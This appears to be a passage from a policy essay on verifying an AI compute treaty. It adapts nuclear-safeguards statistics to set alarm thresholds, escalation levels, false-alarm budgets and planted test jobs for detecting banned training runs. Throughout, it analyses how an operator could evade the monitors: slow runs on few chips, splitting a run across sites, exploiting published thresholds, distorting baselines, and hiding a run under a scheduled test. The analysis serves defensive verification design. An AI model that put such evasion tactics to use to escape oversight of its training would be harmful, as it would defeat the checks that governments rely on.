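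These goals are harder to meet at large plants because measurement error grows with the amount of material, while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. Lyman cites an estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to separate plutonium from 800 tons of spent fuel a year. With a measurement error of 1 percent and one inventory a year, the smallest reliably detectable diversion would be 246 kilograms of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

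These figures imply a standard error of about 75 kilograms. A diversion of 8 kilograms would then raise an alarm 6.2 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for an honest plant. Although the plant's accounts would meet the false-alarm goal, this difference is so small that the penalty would have to be more than 80 times the gain to deter a diversion of that size.

More frequent inventories would help detect a sudden theft. If Rokkasho closed its accounts every month, with the same 1 percent error on a twelfth of the material, inspectors could detect a diversion of about 20 kilograms within one month. But 12 independent tests a year, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would give an honest plant a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

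Monthly inventories would help much less against an operator that took a little at a time. Avenhaus and Zamir show that when the speed of detection doesn't matter, the best test against the diversion plan that is hardest to detect uses only the sum of the monthly MUFs. One month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so the intermediate inventories cancel out of the sum. When early detection matters, the inspector also needs a threshold for each period.

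Compute accounting would be at least as hard as plutonium accounting. The significant quantity is about 0.1 percent of Rokkasho's annual plutonium throughput, while one banned run is 0.04 percent of the illustrative fleet's annual compute capacity. With a 1 percent standard error in annual accounts and the IAEA's error rates, the smallest reliably detectable violation would be about 83 banned runs. A verifier can rerun a sample of the declared work, which has no equivalent for plutonium, but accounts alone would not be enough to verify a cap on single runs.

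The handling of real discrepancies has been less encouraging than the written goals. At a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai, the MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms of plutonium by 1994. Powder was known to stick inside the plant's equipment, but the plant's instruments could measure it only to within about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, which was too imprecise to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted to open the equipment, and the operator refused. After an outside group made the dispute public, the operator spent two years and $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment, which brought the MUF below 10 kilograms.

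A real loss can also go unnoticed. At the British plant Thorp, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. Eight months passed before the plant's accounting staff noticed an anomaly.

Lyman criticizes the agency's reluctance to treat unresolved discrepancies as violations, which has left some of them open for years. He also argues that it should accept more false alarms to improve detection, as travelers accepted stricter airport screening after the September 11 attacks. The comparison works only if the follow-up is cheap. An airport resolves most false alarms by opening a bag, whereas resolving the one at Tokai cost $100 million.

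The IAEA can now relax some routine checks at a country's declared sites if it finds no sign of diversion or undeclared nuclear activity anywhere in that country. In statistical terms, it assumes a lower base rate of violations there. Rivals in a compute treaty would probably demand equal treatment, so the verifier would have to check a state with a clean record as closely as any other.

### Three inspections or seven

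How much error a government will accept is also a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls each number a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from seismologists. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

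The deterrence condition shows why the gap mattered. Suppose, with invented figures, that stations recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year, that five were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognized a test. Three inspections would expose at least one test 28 percent of the time, and seven would do so 55 percent of the time. To deter the tests, the penalty would have to exceed 3.6 times the gain with three inspections and 1.8 times with seven. Seismologists could help estimate the percentages, but they could not measure the penalty or the gain. Nine out of ten inspections would also turn out to be of earthquakes, and every inspection would give foreigners a chance to spy.

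Harack and colleagues write that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They imagine a system that verifies 80 percent of a state's hardware with complete certainty and ask how much the other 20 percent should worry its rivals. They answer that it depends on the political reasons for the agreement. In the illustrative fleet, the unseen 20 percent would be 40,000 chips, which could finish the banned run in about 17 hours. That gap would be too large for a treaty that banned single runs, but perhaps tolerable for one that only slowed the growth of total computing power.

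Daley considers a more modest bargain, in which both sides must declare large training runs and accept monitoring of them but may keep developing AI. Even this would fail if a large lead in AI gave lasting dominance, because the leading state would have no reason to give up the advantage of surprise. In the formula for the highest tolerable rate of false punishment, *G* would be far larger than *V*, so the limit would be close to zero.

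Tolerance for false alarms can change even when the detectors stay the same. Daley warns that domestic opponents of a treaty can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance, and that the extra monitoring may reveal more secrets. A serious missed violation can have a similar effect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite IAEA inspections, after which governments greatly strengthened the inspection system. The inspectors had concentrated on declared sites, and the major violations they missed were at undeclared ones. A better trade-off between detection and false alarms at the declared sites would not have exposed those violations.

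### Do people stop responding?

All these calculations assume that the parties act on alarms at the planned rate. After repeated false alarms, the parties could start to act on a smaller share of alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

In a laboratory experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, published in 1995, about 90 percent of volunteers responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. Analysts who treated flags this way might do little harm. When 960 chips in the illustrative fleet are secretly training, about 13 percent of the telemetry classifier's 7,040 daily flags are real, and analysts who checked a random 13 percent of the flags would still find more than 120 real ones a day. The same habit would do much more harm with treaty alarms, which are few, because governments that acted on only one in eight would lose most of the deterrent effect.

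Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in 1998 that earlier false alarms had little effect on whether coastal residents evacuated before a hurricane. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied collision alerts in American air traffic control, nearly half of which were false, and found that controllers at centers with more false alerts were no less likely to respond. The controllers may have kept trusting the system because they could see on their own screens why most alerts had sounded. If so, a verifier that explained each false alarm to the parties might keep their attention longer than one that only withdrew the alarm.

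These people were protecting themselves or doing a job, and usually had minutes or hours to act. Treaty governments would have days or weeks, and some might welcome an excuse to do nothing. A closer case is Israel in 1973. It partly mobilized its army in the spring, when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and no attack came. In October the signs returned, but Israel ordered full mobilization only on the day that Egypt and Syria attacked. The false alarm was probably only part of the reason, since historians also blame a firm belief among Israeli intelligence officers that Egypt was not ready to fight. Egypt had also repeatedly held exercises near the front, which made its real preparations look routine. An operator could similarly run permitted jobs that resemble training until the other parties stopped asking about them.

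## Matching alarm levels to responses

Governments can tire of asking about false alarms, so a treaty could leave small signals to software and engineers and involve governments only in the few that nobody can explain. Duty officers filtered missile warnings in a similar way before waking senior commanders. The four-level scheme below shows how this might work. Its numbers are illustrative, and a real treaty would have to replace them with measurements from a pilot.

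Suppose the illustrative fleet of 200,000 chips occupies 40 sites of 5,000 chips each, and the telemetry classifier tests every chip once a day. A compliant site then raises 153 false flags a day on average. The standard deviation would be 12 if flags were independent, but suppose common causes raise it to 75. A site's daily score is the number of standard deviations by which its flags exceed the average. Its running score is a CUSUM of the daily scores, with *k* at 0.5 as before.

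| Level | Trigger | Response | Deadline | False-alarm budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logging and repair | Any flag on one chip | Software records the flag, repeats the check and takes faulty hardware out of service | 24 hours | 6,120 a day |
| 2. Technical query | Daily score of 3 or running score of 5 | Verifier secures the site's logs and asks the operator for an explanation | Operator replies in 36 hours and explains in 5 days | 35 a year |
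| 3. Joint review | Daily score of 4, running score of 8, or an unexplained query | Engineers from both sides rerun sampled jobs and test control chips | 14 days | 5 a year |
| 4. Formal notice | Daily score of 4.5 or an unexplained review | Verifier sends the evidence to the governments | 24 hours | 1 in 20 years from daily scores |

Software can handle Level 1 alarms without human involvement. Baker and colleagues expect hardware errors to be very rare and suggest redoing any computation whose result differs widely from the record. The software should include cleared flags in each site's total, because the higher levels depend on that total.

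A level 2 query does not accuse the operator of a violation, because the operator may have made an honest mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. Kimpson compares his detector's alarms to anomalies in nuclear safeguards, which start an inquiry but do not establish a violation. The deadlines for a query come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who cut the Chemical Weapons Convention's ten days to five and warn that even five may be too long. A whole site could do 86 percent of the work in the banned run in five days, so the largest signals have to go straight to a higher level.

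At level 4, the verifier sends governments a notice with the scores, the underlying data and the innocent explanations it has tested, but no verdict. The notice opens a formal investigation, which is the last step in the scheme.

### Deriving the top threshold

Negotiators can decide how many false notices they would tolerate and set the threshold accordingly. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that, in nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's advisers listed the probability of a false alarm among four terms that had to be quantified, along with significant quantities, timely detection and the risk of detection.

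Testing 40 sites every day for 20 years takes 40 × 365 × 20 = 292,000 tests. Allowing one false notice in that time therefore means a false-positive rate of 1 in 292,000, or about 3.4 in a million per test. If scores from honest sites follow a bell curve, an alarm threshold 4.5 standard deviations above the mean gives that rate.

The budget is an average, so even if every assumption held, there would be a 37 percent chance of no false notice in the 20 years and a 26 percent chance of two or more.

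The bell-curve assumption is the weakest. With an average of 153 flags and a standard deviation of 75, a bell curve would give the site a negative number of flags about one day in 50. A pilot would reveal an error this large, and the verifier could correct the scores for it, but smaller errors could go unnoticed.

Suppose the corrected scores follow a curve with slightly heavier tails than a bell curve (Student's *t*-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation). A 30-day pilot at all 40 sites would produce 1,200 scores. About 30 of them would exceed 2 standard deviations, compared with 27 under the bell curve, and that difference is too small to tell the two curves apart. But over 20 years, about 75 scores would exceed 4.5 standard deviations, when the budget allows one. To keep to the budget, the parties would have to raise the threshold to 7.6 standard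 deviations.

Confirming the false-notice rate directly would take too long. By the rule of three, the verifier would need 876,000 tests without a false notice, which would take the 40 sites 60 years. A single year without a false notice would be compatible with as many as 60 in 20 years. Even a threshold for common scores can be hard to estimate. Kimpson set his at a level that 5 percent of declared work should exceed, and when he resampled his two calibration runs, it moved between 0.545 and 0.641. That spread covered about a third of the range from 0.39 to 0.68, where nearly all his declared work scored. The top threshold would be harder to estimate because it concerns scores more than 10,000 times rarer.

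### Two channels at the top level

The parties could avoid relying on such extreme scores by requiring two channels to agree. If a second, independent channel also scored each site daily, a threshold of 2.9 standard deviations on each would be enough. An honest site would exceed 2.9 on a given channel about once in 540 tests, and on both at once about once in 292,000. A pilot could check a rate of 1 in 540 within a few months.

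This works only if the channels make separate mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of one channel's false alarms share a cause with the other's. In the beta-factor model, the chance that both exceed their thresholds on an honest site is

0.05 × 0.00185 + (0.95 × 0.00185)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.000096

Across 292,000 tests, this gives about 28 false notices, or more than one a year. Nearly all come from the first term, which represents shared causes.

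Both thresholds would have to rise to about 3.8 to bring the expected number back to one, which would remove most of the second channel's benefit. Suppose a violation raises the average score on each channel to 4, and the channels' random errors are otherwise independent. With thresholds of 2.9, both channels would detect the violation on 75 percent of days, compared with 31 percent for a single channel with a threshold of 4.5. With thresholds of 3.8, both would detect it on only about 33 percent of days. A second channel would still make tampering harder, but the parties should not relax the thresholds because of it until they have measured how often the two channels fail together.

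### A slow violation

The top level is good at catching fast violations. If an operator used 960 chips at one site for the banned run, the site's daily score would average about 12, and governments would receive notice within about two days of the start of the month-long run.

If the operator used 79 chips and took a year, the daily score would be only 1 higher on average. It would have about an 8 percent chance of reaching 4.5 at least once before the run was complete. The lower alarm levels would detect the run much sooner.

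| Day (average) | Event | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Running score reaches 5, and the verifier sends a query | 3% |
| 16 | Operator's explanation is due | 4% |
| 17 | Running score reaches 8, and a joint review begins | 5% |
| 31 | Review ends | 8% |
| 32 | Governments receive notice if the review found no innocent cause | 9% |

A lasting drift in the site's honest false-positive rate, from 3.06 to about 4.6 percent, would produce the same scores. A high running score therefore leads to a review with control chips rather than directly to a notice.

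AI incident reporting has a similar weakness when its rules apply only to single events. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied escalation rules to ten cases, some based on real incidents. Two cases, on deepfake images and on psychological harm from chatbots, consisted of many events that were each too minor to escalate. The rules caught them only because an earlier step had grouped events with the same root cause. For harms that never stop completely, Gomez and colleagues recommend monitoring for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. The running score monitors the rate of flags in the same way.

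Grouping alarms by cause keeps the verifier from opening several cases for one event. If one update pushes eight sites above a score of 3 on the same night, the verifier should open one case. It should still examine each site within that case, because the update could be cover for a hidden run.

The scheme would miss a run that an operator spread across sites by putting two of its 79 chips at each one. No site's score would noticeably change, and the fleet's total would rise by only about 0.16 standard deviations. The treaty would have to make such a run impractical by limiting the links between sites.

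### The reviewers' workload

Spending ten minutes on each of the 6,120 daily false flags would take nearly 130 people working eight-hour shifts, so level 1 has to be automated.

If all 40 sites were honest, their daily scores would reach 3 about 20 times a year, and their running scores would reach 5 about 16 times. Some of these would coincide, so 35 queries a year is a reasonable number to plan for. The sites would reach the score thresholds for a joint review only about 1.2 times a year. If operators also failed to explain one query in ten, those queries would bring the total to about five reviews a year.

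Suppose a query takes the verifier three person-days, and a review takes six engineers ten working days. Queries would take 105 person-days a year and reviews 300, or about two full-time engineers in all. A compliant fleet would produce more than 45 queries in only about 4 percent of years, so the parties should recheck the detectors if that happens.

*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), a proposal from another field, also plans capacity for false alarms. It describes spacecraft that would inspect satellites for nuclear warheads. It sets the false-positive rate at 1 in 1,000, expects at most about ten false alarms, and makes the inspection fleet large enough to handle them.

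Reviews are the hardest part of the budget to control. Five false reviews a year add up to about 100 in 20 years. If the engineers could not explain two of those, governments would receive two false notices in addition to the one expected from daily scores. To keep the total to one, the parties could raise the top threshold to 4.64, which halves the expected number from daily scores, but the engineers would still have to explain 199 of every 200 innocent cases. That may be too much to expect, since NORAD's engineers could not explain their November 1979 false alarm after four months. Better logs and spare hardware for reruns might do more to prevent false notices than a higher threshold.

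### Escalation in existing proposals

The closest published equivalent is a five-step ladder that Baker and colleagues propose for ambiguous findings. The verifier would start by asking for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the treaty normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Enforcing parties could also impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, to deter an operator from many ambiguous violations. The first two steps resemble levels 2 and 3 here. The shutdown and the penalties belong after a formal notice, because they would harm an innocent operator far more than a query would. Baker and colleagues do not say how strong the evidence should be for each step or how often an innocent operator should expect to face it.

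Scher and colleagues give deadlines but no alarm thresholds. Any party can raise a concern, and if the reply does not settle it, the treaty's Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. The treaty allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each party's territory. That would cover the five false reviews a year in the scheme above, but not the 35 queries. The council would at first include only the United States and China and would approve inspections by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

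In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari draw on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally, so they want anomalies in computing activity to trigger inspections automatically. They leave open how to calibrate the triggers. An automatic trigger removes a political obstacle to catching violators, but it also means governments can no longer quietly dismiss a weak signal. Automatic notices therefore need a stricter limit on false alarms than notices that a council has to approve.

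These gaps are common in the field. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections, but their comparison does not cover dispute resolution.

### Fixing and changing thresholds

The parties should fix the thresholds before any signals arrive. In a typical year, the highest of a compliant fleet's 14,600 daily scores would be about 3.8. A rival that could choose the threshold afterward could always set it just below that score and claim a violation. Similarly, an operator with a score of 4.6 could argue that the threshold should have been 5. The treaty also has to specify in advance how the verifier calculates scores, because a verifier that tried several methods and kept the most alarming result could also make a compliant fleet appear to be in violation.

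A fixed threshold may soon be out of date, however. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 protocols still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months and inspection protocols would need continuous revision. The treaty could fix the budget for false notices and the calibration method, and the verifier could calculate the threshold from witnessed recordings of honest work. If a new generation of chips doubled the daily variation, the verifier could update the standard deviation without renegotiating how many false notices are acceptable.

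People will have to decide some changes. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can immediately change the limits on training runs if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it, and each council member has a veto. This rule would be risky for alarm thresholds, because 30 days with a looser threshold is long enough for the banned run on 960 chips. Emergency changes should be limited to making queries and reviews more frequent. Looser thresholds, and any change to the top level, should require every party's consent and take effect after a delay. No change should apply to a case already open.

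### Publishing thresholds

Published thresholds let an honest operator see a problem coming, and they make the verifier's threat to investigate more credible. A cheater could also use them to work out how much activity would avoid an alarm, but in this scheme that would not help much. An operator could stay below a daily score of 4.5 by using 250 chips, but the daily score would average about 3.2, and the running score would reach 8 within about three days. With 39 chips, the run would take two years, and the running score would still reach 8 after about 12 weeks on average. These estimates assume that the verifier knows the site's honest average. A cheater would probably gain more by distorting that average than by studying the thresholds.

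The detectors' inner workings are more sensitive, because Rahman and Tajdari's simulated evader used them to escape detection. Harack and colleagues list "Transparent infrastructure; secret test content" as a best practice. For the scheme above, this would mean publishing the levels, deadlines and budgets but keeping the classifier's parameters and the audit samples secret. Cankaya's design offers more protection because the verifier can recheck stored records years later with newer software, so a cheater would have to evade tests that did not exist when it ran the job.

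Publishing the budgets would also prepare the public. If governments had announced that they expected 35 false queries a year, a leaked query would be less likely to cause a crisis.

### Trial periods

The parties could run the whole scheme for a year before any penalties apply. They would learn how often each level is triggered and how long operators take to answer a query. Operators could also fix inefficient jobs that look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier give them technical help with this, possibly with compensation for sharing methods that save money.

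A year is too short to test the top threshold directly, but it can reveal a badly wrong assumption about extreme scores. About 20 honest scores would exceed 3 standard deviations during the year if they follow a bell curve, and about 53 would with the slightly heavier tails in the earlier example. If the parties saw a count near 53, they would know to raise the top threshold before a notice had any consequences.

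The exemption from penalties should cover mismatches, late replies and honest mistakes in declarations, but not banned training. Otherwise, an operator could use 960 chips to complete 12 banned runs during the trial year without penalty. The verifier should also keep the year's records so that it can investigate later.

### Planted violations

During the trial year and afterward, the verifier should plant known training jobs to test the detectors. Some should be large and sudden, but others, such as a job on 79 chips for 30 days, should be small enough to test the running score. If the verifier plants 30 jobs in a year and detects them all, it can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 10 percent of similar violations.

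Thirty of these small jobs would use about 71,000 chip-days, or 0.1 percent of the fleet's annual capacity. That is enough for more than two banned runs, so the tests must not leave a useful model behind. Kimpson's detector flagged training just as reliably when the run discarded every update to the model. If other detectors behave the same way, a planted job can discard its updates and still be a realistic test.

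Planted jobs would also help keep analysts alert. With 30 planted jobs and 35 false queries a year, nearly half of the cases reaching level 2 would involve real training, and the analysts would not know which ones.

A test could be mistaken for an attack, as in November 1979. To prevent this, a separate office could commit to a test schedule before the year begins by giving both sides a hash of it. The office would check each new case against the schedule before a query went out, and again before any notice to governments. A few of the operator's staff would have to know about each test, because it would run on the operator's chips. They could start a hidden run on the same night, hoping the office would dismiss all the flags together, so the office should clear only the chips listed for that test.
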